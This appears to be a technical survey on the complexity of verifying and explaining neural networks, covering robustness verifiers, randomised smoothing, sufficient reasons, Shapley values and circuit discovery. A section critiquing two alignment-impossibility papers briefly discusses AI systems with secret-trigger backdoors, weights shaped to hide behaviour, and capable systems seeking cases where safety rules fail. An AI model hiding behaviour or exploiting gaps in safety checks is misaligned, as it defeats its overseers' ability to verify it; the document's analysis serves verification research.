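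Training can make a network easier to verify, usually at some cost in accuracy. Ladner and colleagues report tests of α,β-CROWN on six image classifiers trained for this purpose. Of 60,000 robustness questions, 95% received an answer within 1,000 seconds each. These are three of the six networks:

| Data and allowed change per colour value | Network | Accuracy on unchanged images | Proven accuracy under all allowed changes | Unanswered |
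|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Standard | 83.5% | 66.0% | 6.6% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Wide | 85.4% | 60.3% | 14.3% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Standard | 57.2% | 35.5% | 1.3% |

In the first two rows, so many images are unanswered that either network could be the more robust one. If all the unanswered images are robust, the wide network reaches 74.6% and the standard one 72.6%.

A positive answer from a verifier is also reliable only if the verifier has no bugs. Eight of the 13 programs in the competition gave at least one wrong result or failed to supply a valid counterexample. One benchmark therefore uses networks, much like T above, built from 3-SAT formulas whose answers are already known. In the long term, the organisers want verifiers to output proofs that other programs can check. Rounding is another source of error, because many verifiers assume exact real arithmetic while a deployed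 network rounds its calculations.

### Guarantees from random samples

Randomised smoothing works for networks of any size, because it only requires running the network. Jeremy Cohen, Elan Rosenfeld and Zico Kolter proved the standard guarantee in 2019. It applies to a new classifier, built by adding Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every input value and choosing the label that the original network gives most often. If this label has probability p at some input, the smoothed classifier gives the same label at every input within distance

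R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p),

where a standard normal variable falls below Φ⁻¹(p) with probability p.

Moving the input shifts the distribution of noisy inputs. The network gives the winning label on a set of noisy inputs with total probability p. Of all sets with probability p, the one that loses the most probability under a shift is everything on one side of a plane, with the shift pointing directly away from that side. Even then, the label keeps more than half of the probability until the shift reaches R.

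With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.99, R is 1.16. This is enough to cover a change of 5/255 in each of the 3,072 values of a small colour picture, which moves the picture a distance of 1.09. We have to estimate p from samples. If 100,000 noisy copies all receive the same label, we can be 99.9% confident that p is at least 0.99993, which gives a radius of 3.8σ. Ten million copies would increase it only to 4.8σ. A larger σ also increases the radius, but it blurs the picture and lowers accuracy. The guarantee applies to the majority vote over noisy copies, not to the original network's label for the picture.

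Averaging over noise limits how quickly the smoothed classifier can change, which is why a finite sample can certify a whole region. Ordinary tests have no such limit. If n random tests produce no failures, we can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 3/n, or 0.1% for 3,000 tests. Like the bounds on test error, this result holds only for inputs from the distribution tested. Estimating much rarer failures requires other methods.

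### Does hardness rule out certified alignment?

Two unrefereed papers argue that complexity theory makes it impossible to certify that an AI system is aligned, meaning roughly that it behaves as people intend. *The Alignment Trap* (Yao, 2025) proves that checking a system's safety on every input is coNP-complete. The proof takes a formula with m variables and builds a system that reads m bits and behaves unsafely exactly when they make the formula false. This part is sound and similar to the reduction above.

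Yao then extends the result to systems that may fail on a small share of inputs. The proof works for any tolerated share below 2^−m, because a system that fails on any of the 2^m possible m-bit inputs fails on at least that share. He claims that a tolerance of one in a billion, which he considers necessary for high-stakes uses, is therefore intractable to verify for any sufficiently complex system. But the threshold shrinks as the inputs get longer, so the proof covers this tolerance only up to 29 bits, where there are at most 537 million inputs and a computer can test them all. For inputs of any length, about three billion random tests without a failure would support the required rate with 95% confidence. Such testing needs realistic inputs and a reliable way to recognise failures, but coNP-hardness does not rule it out.

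In another of his theorems, a secret key supposedly makes a system's unsafe behaviour exponentially hard to detect, even after attempts to align it. But the system he constructs behaves catastrophically on about half of all inputs, so a run of 20 random tests would miss the problem only about one time in a million. The theorem does not cover a system that misbehaves only after a secret trigger phrase, which would be much harder to catch.

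Yao also claims that robustly safe networks have zero volume in the space of possible weights, and that training will therefore never find one. His proof treats the safety margin as a continuous function of the weights, which contradicts the claim. If one network exceeds the required margin, so do all networks with sufficiently similar weights, and these fill a region of positive volume.

In *No Certificate for Alignment*, Agarwal (2026) argues that no procedure for certifying alignment can be sound, complete and fast at once. A sound procedure never certifies a misaligned system, a complete one certifies every aligned system, and a fast one takes time polynomial in the size of the network. For ReLU networks, this follows if P ≠ NP, because verifying them is NP-complete. For systems that can simulate any program, it follows from Rice's theorem, which shows that no algorithm can decide a non-trivial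 property of what arbitrary programs compute. Agarwal acknowledges that deployed language models are not in this second group, because they have fixed context and finite precision.

She presents a second barrier that would remain even if P = NP. A fast procedure can query only finitely many inputs, and a misaligned system could answer all of them just as an aligned one would. But her definition gives the verifier the network itself, while in this proof the verifier can only observe outputs. In her example, a system outputs 1 when x exceeds a threshold θ and counts as aligned if θ is at most 0.05. A verifier with access to the weights can read θ directly. Similarly, the proof for the two-unit network above covers infinitely many inputs without running the network on any of them. The argument does apply to outside auditors who can only query a model.

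Agarwal trained a network with two inputs and 32 hidden units to keep its output above 0.5 on a square region. Interval propagation proved this for a box covering 49% of the region but failed for one covering 64%. The failure reflects the looseness of interval bounds. It does not show that verification is impossible either, because 32 ReLUs divide a plane into at most 529 pieces, the network is linear on each, and checking all of them would settle the question.

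Both papers draw conclusions about particular systems from results about all networks. Even if P ≠ NP, a fast and sound verifier may certify the one network that a developer wants to deploy, and developers can choose a network that is easy to verify. Even networks that compute the same function can differ in how hard they are to verify. Ladner and colleagues describe a tool called Relusplitter that rewrites a network so that more of its ReLUs switch between active and inactive on the region, which makes verification harder but leaves the network's outputs unchanged.

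Yao defends worst-case analysis by arguing that capable AI systems will seek out the rare situations in which safety rules fail. This is a good reason to demand a guarantee for every *input*, which verification already provides. NP-hardness, however, concerns the worst case over *networks*, and a system that exploits unusual inputs need not have weights that are hard to analyse. The worst case over networks would matter if someone, or the training process, shaped the weights to hide a behaviour.

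### Deciding what to verify

Verification also needs a precise property to check, and both authors recognise this as a problem. Engineers can write such a property for some systems. ACAS Xu, a set of 45 small networks that advise aircraft on avoiding collisions, takes five numbers that describe the positions and motion of two aircraft, so its designers could specify which advice is acceptable for given ranges of these numbers.

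Correct behaviour is much harder to specify for language. One competition benchmark, safeNLP, includes a classifier that should recognise when a user is asking whether they are talking to a robot. Its creators generated variations of each question, converted them into vectors of 30 numbers and drew the smallest box around them. Verifiers then check whether the classifier gives the right answer throughout the box. But a new way of asking the question may produce a vector outside the box, and the proof does not cover the separate network that turns sentences into vectors.

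Nobody has written down the set of relevant inputs for a requirement such as "do not manipulate people", or a formula that identifies a violation. Proving P = NP would not provide either, and a large network would be just as hard to verify if we had both.

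## Explaining a single decision

Verification checks a property that someone specified in advance, but a person affected by a decision usually wants to know why the network made that decision on that input. To measure how hard this question is to answer, we first have to restate it as exact problems.

### Three problems about one decision

Barceló, Monet and colleagues (2020), in *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity*, do this for models with yes/no features and a yes/no output. They define three problems:

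- Minimum change: how few features can we flip and still change the decision?
- Smallest sufficient reason: what is the smallest set of features that fixes the decision whatever values the other features take?
- Counting completions: if we fix some features, how many of the ways to fill in the rest lead to a "yes"?

A majority vote over five features is small enough to solve by hand. If features 1 to 4 are yes and feature 5 is no, the decision is yes. Flipping one yes leaves three, which is still a majority, but flipping two changes the decision, so the minimum change is 2. Any three of the yes features form a sufficient reason. Two are not enough, because the other three features could all be no. If only features 1 and 2 are fixed at yes, the other three have eight possible combinations. Only the combination with three noes changes the decision, so seven of the eight completions keep it.

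### How hard each problem is

Barceló and colleagues compare perceptrons, decision diagrams, and ReLU networks with hidden layers. A perceptron outputs yes if a weighted sum of the input's features reaches a threshold. A decision diagram is a flowchart that checks one feature at a time, and no path through it checks the same feature twice. Decision trees are a special case of decision diagrams.

| Problem | Decision diagrams | Perceptrons | ReLU networks |
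|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum change | In P | In P | NP-complete |
| Smallest sufficient reason | NP-complete | In P | Σ2p-complete |
| Checking a proposed sufficient reason | In P | In P | coNP-complete |
| Counting completions | In P | #P-complete | #P-complete |

Each feature affects a perceptron's sum separately, so we can find both a minimum change and a smallest sufficient reason by sorting the features by how strongly they support the decision and working down the list. For example, suppose a perceptron outputs yes when 4a + 3b + 2c + d is at least 5, and all four features are 1, so the sum is 10. Flipping a and b lowers the sum to 3, while flipping only one feature leaves it at 6 or more, so the minimum change is two features. Fixing a and b guarantees a sum of at least 7, while fixing only one feature can't guarantee more than 4, so the smallest sufficient reason also has two features.

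Counting is harder for a perceptron because the exact count depends on how all the weights combine. A fast algorithm can still approximate a perceptron's count to any chosen relative accuracy, but under standard assumptions, no fast algorithm can do this for ReLU networks.

Counting is easy for a decision diagram because we can work backwards from the ends of the flowchart and add up the results. Finding the smallest sufficient reason is hard even for a decision tree. For every branch that ends in the opposite decision, the reason must include a feature whose value rules that branch out. Choosing the fewest features that rule out all these branches is a covering problem, and such problems are typically NP-hard.

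So one problem is easier for perceptrons than for decision diagrams, and another is harder. In every row, the problem is at least as hard for ReLU networks as for the other two models, even when the networks have only a few layers. To compare shallow and deep networks, Barceló and colleagues treat the number of permitted flips as a small, separate parameter. By this measure, minimum change is easier for networks with 6 layers than for networks with 36, if the weights have few digits and an unproven hierarchy of complexity classes is strict.

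### Why the smallest sufficient reason is at Σ2p

If someone claims that two flips can change a network's decision, the flipped input is a certificate, and we can check it by running the network once. A sufficient reason is much harder to check. If someone proposes ten of a network's 100 features as a sufficient reason, the other 90 have about 10^27 completions, and the decision must be the same on all of them. This check is a verification problem in which some inputs stay fixed, so it is coNP-complete.

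The full problem is therefore to decide whether there is a small set of features that keeps the decision the same for every completion. In the example, there are about 1.7 × 10^13 sets of ten features to choose from. Questions of this form make up the class Σ2p, and Barceló and colleagues prove that this problem is as hard as any other in the class. Refaeli and colleagues point out that this means a polynomial number of verification queries is not enough in the worst case, under standard assumptions, even if each query is answered instantly.

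Most practical methods therefore look for a subset-minimal reason, a sufficient reason that stops being sufficient if we remove any of its features. They start with all features fixed and free them one at a time. A feature stays free if a verifier proves that the decision still cannot change. This takes one query per feature, but the result can be larger than the smallest sufficient reason. For x₁ OR (x₂ AND x₃), when all three features are yes, a method that frees x₁ first ends with {x₂, x₃}, although x₁ alone is enough.

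### Reasons that hold most of the time

A sufficient reason must hold for every completion, even unusual ones, so it may include nearly all the features. *The Computational Complexity of Understanding Network Decisions* (Wäldchen, Macdonald and colleagues, 2019) studies sets of features that preserve the decision for at least a share δ of completions. In the majority vote, fixing features 1 and 2 preserves the decision for 87.5% of completions, so those two features are enough if δ is 85%.

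This makes the explanation shorter but the exact problem harder. For any δ with 1/2 ≤ δ < 1, deciding whether a set of a given size exists is complete for NP^PP. This class contains the problems whose yes-answers have short certificates that we could check quickly if we could look up exact counts. According to *A Rate-Distortion Framework for Explaining Neural Network Decisions* (2019), theorists assume NP^PP is much harder than NP.

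Counting is a problem only when the share is extremely close to δ. About 3,700 random completions are enough to tell, with 99% confidence, whether a set keeps the decision for at least 95% of completions or for at most 90%. Finding the smallest set stays hard even with this tolerance. Wäldchen and colleagues prove that, unless P = NP, no fast algorithm can always come within a factor of d^(1−α) of the smallest size, where d is the number of features and α is any positive constant. Returning all d features is never off by more than a factor of d, so in the worst case a fast algorithm can do little better than that.

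Fixing more features can also lower the share. Fixing features 1 and 2 keeps the decision for 87.5% of completions, but if we also fix feature 5, the only feature whose value is no, the share drops to 75%. As a result, a set may contain a much smaller set that works, even if removing any single feature from the larger set would make it fail. *Unifying Formal Explanations* (Bassan, Huang and Katz, 2026) cites a proof that finding a subset-minimal set of this kind is NP-hard even for decision trees. Because of this hardness, *On Computing Probabilistic Abductive Explanations* (2022) uses weaker notions of minimality and concentrates on decision trees and naive Bayes classifiers, for which the computation was practical in its experiments.

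### Shapley values

Shapley values, which come from game theory, give each feature a score instead of selecting a set. Let v(S) be the share of completions that lead to "yes" when the features in S are fixed. The Shapley value of feature i is

φᵢ = Σ [|S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d!] · (v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)),

where the sum runs over all sets S that do not contain i. This is the average change in v when we fix the features one by one in a random order and reach feature i.

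In the majority vote, fixing feature 5 after 0, 1, 2, 3 or 4 of the others changes the share of "yes" by −3/16, −3/16, −1/8, 0 or 0, respectively. The five positions are equally likely, so the Shapley value of feature 5 is the average of these changes, −0.1. The other four features each have a value of 0.15.

The five values add up to 0.5, which is the decision, 1, minus the share of all inputs that lead to "yes", 1/2. The same relation holds for every model, so we can use exact Shapley values to calculate how many inputs a model accepts. Counting those inputs is #P-hard for perceptrons and ReLU networks, so computing exact Shapley values is #P-hard for them too.

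Guy Van den Broeck and colleagues proved that the converse holds for independent features. If we can compute a model's average output quickly, we can also compute its Shapley values quickly. Shapley values are therefore easy to compute for decision trees and for weighted sums without a threshold. In such a sum, a feature's Shapley value is its weight times the difference between the feature and its average. They also showed that dependence between features can make Shapley values hard to compute even for very simple models. In 2025, Reda Marzouk and colleagues extended the hardness results to other common versions of Shapley values, for many neural networks and tree ensembles.

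These results concern exact values. Because a Shapley value is an average, we can estimate it by repeatedly drawing a random order and a random completion, running the model with feature i free and again with it fixed, and averaging the differences. By Hoeffding's inequality, about 74,000 draws give one feature's value to within 0.01 with 95% confidence, regardless of the network's size.

### One decision or the whole model

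A *local* explanation covers one decision, while a *global* one covers the model's behaviour on all inputs. In 2024, Shahaf Bassan, Guy Amir and Guy Katz studied global sufficient reasons, which are sets of features that determine the output on every input. They showed that each model has exactly one subset-minimal global sufficient reason, the set of all features that ever affect the output. For the majority vote, this set contains all five features, so the explanation is not very informative.

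For a ReLU network, the global problem is easier than the local one because there is only one candidate set. To prove that k features are not enough, we can list k + 1 features that matter, each with an input on which flipping that feature changes the output. This list is a short certificate for a "no" answer, so the problem is in coNP instead of at Σ2p.

For a perceptron, the global problem is harder than the local one, which only required sorting. If the perceptron has whole-number weights and a threshold of 1,000, a feature of weight 1 matters only if some of the other weights add up to exactly 999. Deciding whether they do is the subset-sum problem, which is NP-complete.

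Bassan, Huang and Katz extend the comparison to explanations that hold with some probability. For a global reason, they average, over all inputs, the probability of keeping the decision. In the majority vote, fixing 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 or 5 features gives averages of 50%, 57%, 64%, 72%, 81% and 100%. Unlike the local share, this average never falls when we fix another feature. Removing features one at a time until none can go therefore always produces a subset-minimal set.

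This procedure takes polynomial time for decision trees with independent features, while the local problem is NP-hard. The procedure also works for any network if a finite data set replaces the full range of inputs, since we can then compute the probabilities by running the network a limited number of times. The local problem is still NP-hard in this setting. But the global guarantee holds only for that data set, so the network may behave differently on inputs the data do not represent.

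### Keeping the inputs realistic

A sufficient reason must guarantee the decision however the remaining features are filled in, including in ways that would never occur. Amir, Bassan and Katz (2024), in *Hard to Explain*, give the example of a decision tree that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones. Some pixels may determine the decision for every real digit but not when the rest of the picture shows a cat.

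Limiting the completions to realistic inputs can make reasons shorter. In the majority vote, suppose features 1 and 2 always agree in real data. Features 1 and 3 are then a sufficient reason, because feature 2 must also be yes.

To consider only realistic inputs, we need a second model that recognises them, and it may be much more complicated than the model being explained. Amir and colleagues prove that this second model dominates the complexity of computing the explanation. For a decision tree, finding a subset-minimal sufficient reason takes polynomial time without the second model but becomes NP-hard if the second model is a neural network. This is because a completion that changes the tree's decision now matters only if the network accepts it, and deciding whether a network accepts at least one input from a given set is NP-hard.

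Amir and colleagues show that neural networks and decision trees can combine a classifier and a detector of realistic inputs in one model of the same type, but that linear classifiers cannot, assuming P ≠ NP.

### What verifiers can explain today

Methods that use verifiers usually let each free feature change only by a limited amount, since few sets would be sufficient if pixels could take any value. In *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks*, De Palma, Dolcetti and Urban (2026) tested four image classifiers with between 20 and 230,000 ReLUs. On the smallest, the standard method took about three minutes per handwritten digit and gave explanations averaging 71 of the 784 pixels. A faster existing method, which frees many pixels at once, took about 65 seconds. The paper's new algorithm reuses work from earlier queries and looks for counterexamples close to where the last search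 ended. It was up to 13 times faster than the earlier methods on the smallest network and up to 16 times faster on one with 100 ReLUs.

On larger networks, many queries time out. Under the usual definition, the pixel being tested then stays in the explanation, although it may not matter. De Palma, Dolcetti and Urban instead label such pixels "unknown" and let them vary in later queries. This makes counterexamples easier to find and separates the pixels shown to matter from those whose queries timed out.

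| ReLUs | Images | Pixels in the usual explanation | Time per image | Time with "unknown" label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24,600 | MNIST | 248 | 45 minutes | 10 minutes |
| 24,600 | CIFAR-10 | 461 | 2.5 hours | 19 minutes |
| 230,000 | MNIST | 452 | 4.0 hours | 74 minutes |
| 230,000 | CIFAR-10 | 731 | 7.1 hours | 1.8 hours |

These are averages over ten images for the smaller network and only three for the larger one. On the larger network, the usual explanation of a digit covered more than half the picture, and the verifier found no counterexample for any of those pixels. With the new label, an average of 207 pixels had counterexamples and 249 remained unknown. Both networks had also been trained to be easier to verify.

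Another way to save time is to verify a smaller network. In *Explaining, Fast and Slow*, Bassan, Elboher and colleagues (2025) merge neurons that behave similarly and have the smaller network output a range guaranteed to contain the original's output. Any set that is sufficient for the smaller network is also sufficient for the original. If the set is too large, the method restores some neurons and tries again.

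A list of fixed features can also be a poor description of how a model decides. The condition "at least three of the five features are yes" describes the majority vote better than any list of three features. *Neuron Activation-based Computation of Logical Explanations for Deep Neural Networks* (Kolárik, Labbaf and colleagues, 2026) uses general logic solvers to find conditions that relate several features. To make this practical for deep networks, the method can hold selected neurons in the state, active or inactive, that they have on the input being explained. The resulting formulas are still large and complicated, and people need further tools to interpret them.

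### Networks that are easier to explain

A neural additive model gives each feature its own small network and adds up the networks' outputs. It can represent a curved effect of income or age, but not an interaction between the two. Its smallest sufficient reasons are almost as easy to find as a perceptron's.

Suppose the model outputs yes when the total is at least 0. The total is 5, and changing each of five features could lower it by at most 4, 3, 2, 1 and 1. If all five were free, the total could fall by 11, and the decision could change. If the two features with the largest effects are fixed, the total could fall by only 4, so these two form a smallest sufficient reason. A verifier can find how far each feature could lower the total by analysing only small networks with one input.

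Bassan, Elboher and colleagues (2026), in *Provably Explaining Neural Additive Models*, turn this idea into an algorithm. The algorithm bounds each feature's effect just precisely enough to rank the features, then uses binary search to find how many it must fix. They compared it with the standard method of freeing features one at a time, in either their listed order or an order based on sensitivity. The table gives the average number of features and the time per explanation.

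| Data set | New algorithm | Standard, listed order | Standard, by sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breast Cancer | 4.0 features, 36 s | 16.6 features, 635 s | 16.3 features, 637 s |
| CREDIT | 3.8 features, 133 s | 12.4 features, 474 s | 3.8 features, 408 s |
| FICO HELOC | 5.6 features, 318 s | 15.6 features, 146 s | 9.5 features, 250 s |

The new algorithm found the shortest explanations, but on FICO HELOC, a credit-risk data set, it was slower than both alternatives. The team also tried replacing each verification query with 1,000 evenly spaced samples. Sampling took five to seven seconds, but the verifier α,β-CROWN could confirm only 31% of the resulting explanations on CREDIT and 25% on FICO HELOC. Samples can miss a narrow dip in one feature's effect that is deep enough to change the decision.

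Additive models lose this advantage once features interact. Refaeli and colleagues prove that the problem is again Σ2p-hard, even if each small network takes at most a constant number of features. The verification example built from a 3-SAT formula shows part of the reason. It adds one penalty per clause, and each penalty depends on at most three variables, but deciding whether the total can reach 0 is still NP-hard.

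Refaeli and colleagues identify two ways to avoid this. One is to limit how much the groups of interacting features overlap. The other is to require a stronger form of sufficiency, which must hold even if a shared feature takes different values in different small networks. For example, suppose two networks share feature 2. The first outputs −2 when the feature is no and 3 when it is yes, and the second outputs 3 when it is no and −2 when it is yes. The total is 1 in both cases, so feature 2 can stay free. Under the stronger condition, the feature could be no in the first network and yes in the second, for a total of −4, so it must be fixed. Explanations that meet this condition are sometimes larger than necessary, but they are still valid and much easier to compute.

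### Does "cheap to compute" mean "interpretable"?

Barceló and colleagues define one type of model as more interpretable than another for a given problem if the problem is in a lower complexity class for the first type. Amir and colleagues describe the idea more bluntly, calling a model interpretable if we can compute its explanations efficiently and uninterpretable otherwise.

A decision can be easy for a computer to explain and still hard for a person to understand. For a perceptron that takes a majority vote over 999,999 features, a computer can find a smallest sufficient reason almost instantly, but that reason contains 500,000 features. Reading them at one per second would take nearly six days. ReLU networks are hard to explain in general, but one with five yes/no inputs can be written as a table of 32 rows, which anyone can read. The complexity class describes how the computation needed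 to find an explanation grows in the worst case. It doesn't determine how long the explanation will be or whether its features will mean anything to the reader.

Barceló and colleagues anticipate much of this objection. They do not claim that their definition is the right one, and they acknowledge that most definitions of interpretability depend on subjective judgement. They wanted to test whether a formal measure matches the common belief that linear models and decision trees are easier to interpret than neural networks, and for most of their problems it does. They also accept that the ranking depends on the choice of problems, and they suggest replacing worst-case analysis with parameters that better reflect difficulty in practice.

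Bassan, Huang and Katz also defend these explanations by citing experiments in which sufficient and contrastive reasons helped people predict a model's behaviour better than lists of importance scores did. Those experiments support short reasons, which is why so much of this research looks for the smallest ones. Even when the shortest reason can be computed efficiently, people can use it only if it is short enough to read.

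## Finding mechanisms inside a network and proving what they do

A sufficient reason lists the input features that determine a decision, but it doesn't describe the computation between input and output. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to describe that computation, often by looking for a subnetwork, which is a set of neurons or other components that carries out one behaviour. To test a candidate, they switch off all the other components, for example by setting their outputs to zero or to their average values, and check whether the behaviour remains.

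### Four meanings of "minimal"

A subnetwork is sufficient if it reproduces the behaviour on its own. The whole network is always sufficient, so the aim is to find a small subnetwork. Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, use a toy network to show that "minimal" can mean several things. The network has two input bits, x and y, and six components:

- A outputs y.
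- B and C both output x.
- D and E both output x XOR y, which is 1 when x and y differ.
- F always outputs 0.

The network outputs 1 if an odd number of components output 1. B and C cancel, as do D and E, so the output is always y.

| Type of sufficient subnetwork | Condition | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Quasi-minimal | Removing at least one known component breaks it | A to F (removing A breaks it, although F is useless) |
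| Locally minimal | Removing any single component breaks it | A, B, C |
| Subset-minimal | Removing any group of components breaks it | B, D |
| Smallest | No sufficient subnetwork has fewer components | A |

The set {A, B, C} is not subset-minimal, because removing B and C together leaves A, which is sufficient. Adding a component can also make a sufficient subnetwork insufficient, since A alone outputs y but A and B together output x XOR y. This can't happen with sufficient reasons, because once some input features determine the decision, fixing another feature leaves it determined.

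A set of components is necessary if every sufficient subnetwork contains at least one component from the set. Removing a necessary set therefore disables the behaviour even if the network has several ways of producing it. In the toy network, A, B and C form a necessary set.

### Which searches are hard

In *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025) classified the complexity of these searches for multilayer perceptrons, which are ordinary layered networks without attention. They treated each neuron as a component and considered the network's behaviour either on one given input or on all inputs.

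| Problem | One input | All inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Is there a sufficient subnetwork of at most u neurons? | NP-complete | Σ2p-complete |
| Can removing at most u neurons change the output? | NP-complete | NP-hard, in Σ2p |
| Is there a necessary set of at most u neurons? | NP-hard, in Σ2p | NP-hard, in Σ2p |
| How many sufficient subnetworks are there? | #P-complete | #P-hard |
| Find a quasi-minimal sufficient subnetwork | In P | Open |

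We can check a proposed subnetwork on one input by running it once, so the first problem is in NP. If the subnetwork must work on all inputs, the complexity rises to Σ2p, as it did for sufficient reasons.

The clique problem, the search for k mutually linked points in a graph, shows why finding a small subnetwork is hard even for one input. Any graph with at least k(k − 1)/2 links can be turned into a network whose single input is 1. One neuron for each point copies the input. One neuron for each link computes ReLU(a + b − 1), where a and b are the outputs of its two end points' neurons, so it outputs 1 only if both of those neurons are present. The network outputs "yes" if at least k(k − 1)/2 link neurons output 1.

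A sufficient subnetwork must keep k(k − 1)/2 link neurons and the neurons for all their end points. Fewer than k points have too few links between them, so the subnetwork needs at least k + k(k − 1)/2 hidden neurons. That number is enough only if the graph contains k points that are all linked to each other. For k = 3, a sufficient subnetwork with six hidden neurons exists exactly when the graph contains a triangle.

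This network has only two hidden layers, one input and small weights, so limiting those quantities doesn't make the search easy. Adolfi and colleagues prove that finding a small sufficient subnetwork remains hard even when the network's depth, number of inputs, number of outputs and largest weight are all small, as is the subnetwork itself. Under a standard conjecture, no algorithm can confine the exponential growth of its running time to these quantities. The conjecture is weaker than the exponential time hypothesis, so it could be true even if that hypothesis is false.

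Finding an approximate answer is also hard. Under standard assumptions, no fast algorithm can always come within a fixed number of neurons of the smallest size, and there is some percentage within which no fast algorithm can always come. The second result doesn't by itself rule out a fast algorithm that always stays within some larger fixed factor.

Some questions about a network's neurons are easy to answer. A fast algorithm can find all the neurons that respond strongly to every picture in one set and weakly to every picture in another, because it only has to run the network on each picture. It is also practical to test whether a behaviour on one input persists whichever neurons on a short list are removed, since a list of 20 neurons has only about a million combinations to try.

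### Finding a quasi-minimal subnetwork

Adolfi and colleagues find a quasi-minimal subnetwork by binary search:

1. Put the neurons in some order for removal. Removing none of them preserves the behaviour, and removing all of them breaks it.
2. Remove the first half of the list and test what remains.
3. If the behaviour survives, the next test removes more neurons. If it fails, the next test removes fewer.
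4. Continue until removing the first i neurons preserves the behaviour and removing one more breaks it.

The neurons that remain after the first i removals form a sufficient subnetwork, and removing neuron i + 1 as well breaks it. For a network with a million neurons, the method takes about 20 tests. It works even though adding neurons can break a subnetwork, because it only has to find one place in the list where the behaviour changes from surviving to failing.

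In the toy network, suppose the components are removed in the order F, E, D, C, B, A. Removing the first three leaves A, B and C, which are sufficient. Removing the first four leaves A and B, which are not. The search therefore returns A, B and C after two tests, with C as the breaking point. This set is three times the smallest possible size. Removing components one at a time in the same order would stop at the larger set A to E, because D and E cancel each other and removing E alone would leave D uncancelled.

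A quasi-minimal subnetwork may contain many useless neurons, so the order in which neurons are removed matters in practice. In 2023, Conmy and colleagues published an automated method that removes components one at a time when doing so has little effect. Adolfi and colleagues note that fast methods like this are unlikely to solve the hard problems in general but are well suited to finding quasi-minimal subnetworks.

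They also suggest that hardness explains why heuristics often disagree or find subnetworks that fail on other inputs. The theorems don't establish this, because they concern the worst case over networks. A subnetwork tested on only a few inputs may fail on others even when a better one is easy to find.

### Subnetworks with a guarantee

Hadad and colleagues replace tests on individual inputs with a verifier. They place a copy of the network, with everything outside the subnetwork switched off, next to the original and feed both the same input. The verifier, α,β-CROWN, then tries to prove that the two outputs differ by no more than a set tolerance for every input in a region around the chosen inputs. Their algorithm removes components one at a time and keeps each removal only if the proof succeeds.

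The components are neurons for MNIST and, for the other data sets, convolutional filters, which detect small visual patterns. The table gives averages over 100 subnetworks per data set. The third column shows how many of the subnetworks found by sampling stayed within the tolerance throughout the region.

| Data | Size, sampling | Within tolerance, sampling | Size, verified | Time, verified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
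| CIFAR-10 | 16.5 filters | 46.5% | 19.2 filters | 50 minutes |
| MNIST | 12.6 neurons | 19.2% | 15.8 neurons | 10 minutes |
| GTSRB (traffic signs) | 28.9 filters | 27.6% | 29.6 filters | 17 minutes |
| TaxiNet (runway images) | 5.8 filters | 9.5% | 6.8 filters | 3 minutes |

Sampling took less than a third of a second on average. The verified subnetworks all meet the tolerance by construction, though they have a few extra components. The guarantee covers only small regions around particular inputs, and the networks are small image classifiers.

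The result also depends on what replaces the removed components. Setting them to zero is arbitrary, so Hadad and colleagues also let them take any values that the network could produce for inputs in a given region. Of the subnetworks found with zeros or averages, 33% to 63% passed this stricter test, depending on the data set and method. Verified search again produced subnetworks of similar size, but took 90 minutes on CIFAR-10.

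If the missing components can take these values in any combination, a sufficient subnetwork stays sufficient when a component is added, because the component's actual value was already among those allowed. Removing components one at a time then always ends with a subset-minimal subnetwork. This stricter definition can make the resulting subnetwork much larger. In the toy network, A alone is no longer sufficient, because a change in any one of B to E would flip the output, so all five components are now needed.

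It also gives a way to prove that a subnetwork is the smallest. Hadad and colleagues look for small groups of components whose removal breaks the behaviour, because every sufficient subnetwork must contain at least one member of each group. If the groups are {A} and {B, C}, for example, at least two components are needed. In the experiments they searched for groups of up to three components, and the resulting lower bound on size sometimes equalled the size of the subnetwork already found.

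### What a finite number of experiments can establish

Verification is too expensive for language models, but experiments on random prompts can still support statistical guarantees. He, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Same behavior, different mechanism*, ask how many experiments a claim about a mechanism requires. Their answer depends on the information distance

D* = max_w min_θ′ Σ_a w_a · KL(P_θ,a ‖ P_θ′,a),

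where θ is the actual mechanism, θ′ ranges over all mechanisms that would make the claim false, w_a is the share of trials that use intervention a, and P_θ,a is the distribution of results. D* measures how much a trial reveals, on average, about the difference between the actual mechanism and the closest one that contradicts the claim. A method with error probability α that is sure to confirm a true claim needs at least ln(1/α)/D* trials on average.

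Suppose we claim that an intervention succeeds more than 90% of the time, and we allow a 5% chance of error. The bound is about 180 trials if the true rate is 95%, and about 5,200 if it is 91%. It grows roughly with the inverse square of the gap between the true rate and 90%.

If D* is zero, no number of trials is enough. He and colleagues construct a recurrent network and a feed-forward chain that give the same distribution of outputs for every input at a chosen delay, so input–output tests at that delay cannot distinguish them. Recording one internal unit, however, gives odds of 20 to 1 after about 17 trials.

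The experiments on language models use pairs of prompts. For example, the first prompt might be "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", which the model should continue with "Mary". The second prompt repeats Mary's name instead of John's, so the correct answer is "John". The researcher runs the model on the first prompt but replaces the outputs of a few attention heads, the parallel attention units in each layer, with their outputs from the second. The intervention succeeds if the model now prefers "John".

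To test the claim that some set of at most k heads succeeds more than 90% of the time, the method keeps an evidence score for each candidate set:

1. Every score starts at 1. After each trial, the method multiplies the candidate's score by a factor that compares how likely the result is above the threshold and at or below it.
2. If no candidate exceeds the threshold, the expected average score never rises above 1. The chance that the average ever reaches 20 is then at most 5%.
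3. If one candidate clearly exceeds the threshold, its score grows exponentially and raises the average to 20.

With 1,000 candidates, the successful one needs a score of about 20,000 instead of 20. Because the score grows exponentially with the number of trials, reaching 20,000 takes only about 3.3 times as many trials as reaching 20.

He and colleagues tested seven language models with 0.4 to 7.6 billion weights on three tasks. Before running the experiments, they registered each claim and predicted how many interventions it would take to test. They confirmed 220 of 223 claims, using between 32 and 45,000 interventions, and 89% of the counts fell within the predicted range.

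Showing that no smaller set is enough takes many more interventions. Ruling out single heads took about 1,000 interventions per model, and ruling out pairs took 100,000 to 300,000, or about two per pair. The model with the fewest heads has 336, which form about 6.3 million sets of three. At two interventions per set, ruling out all of them would take more than 12 million.

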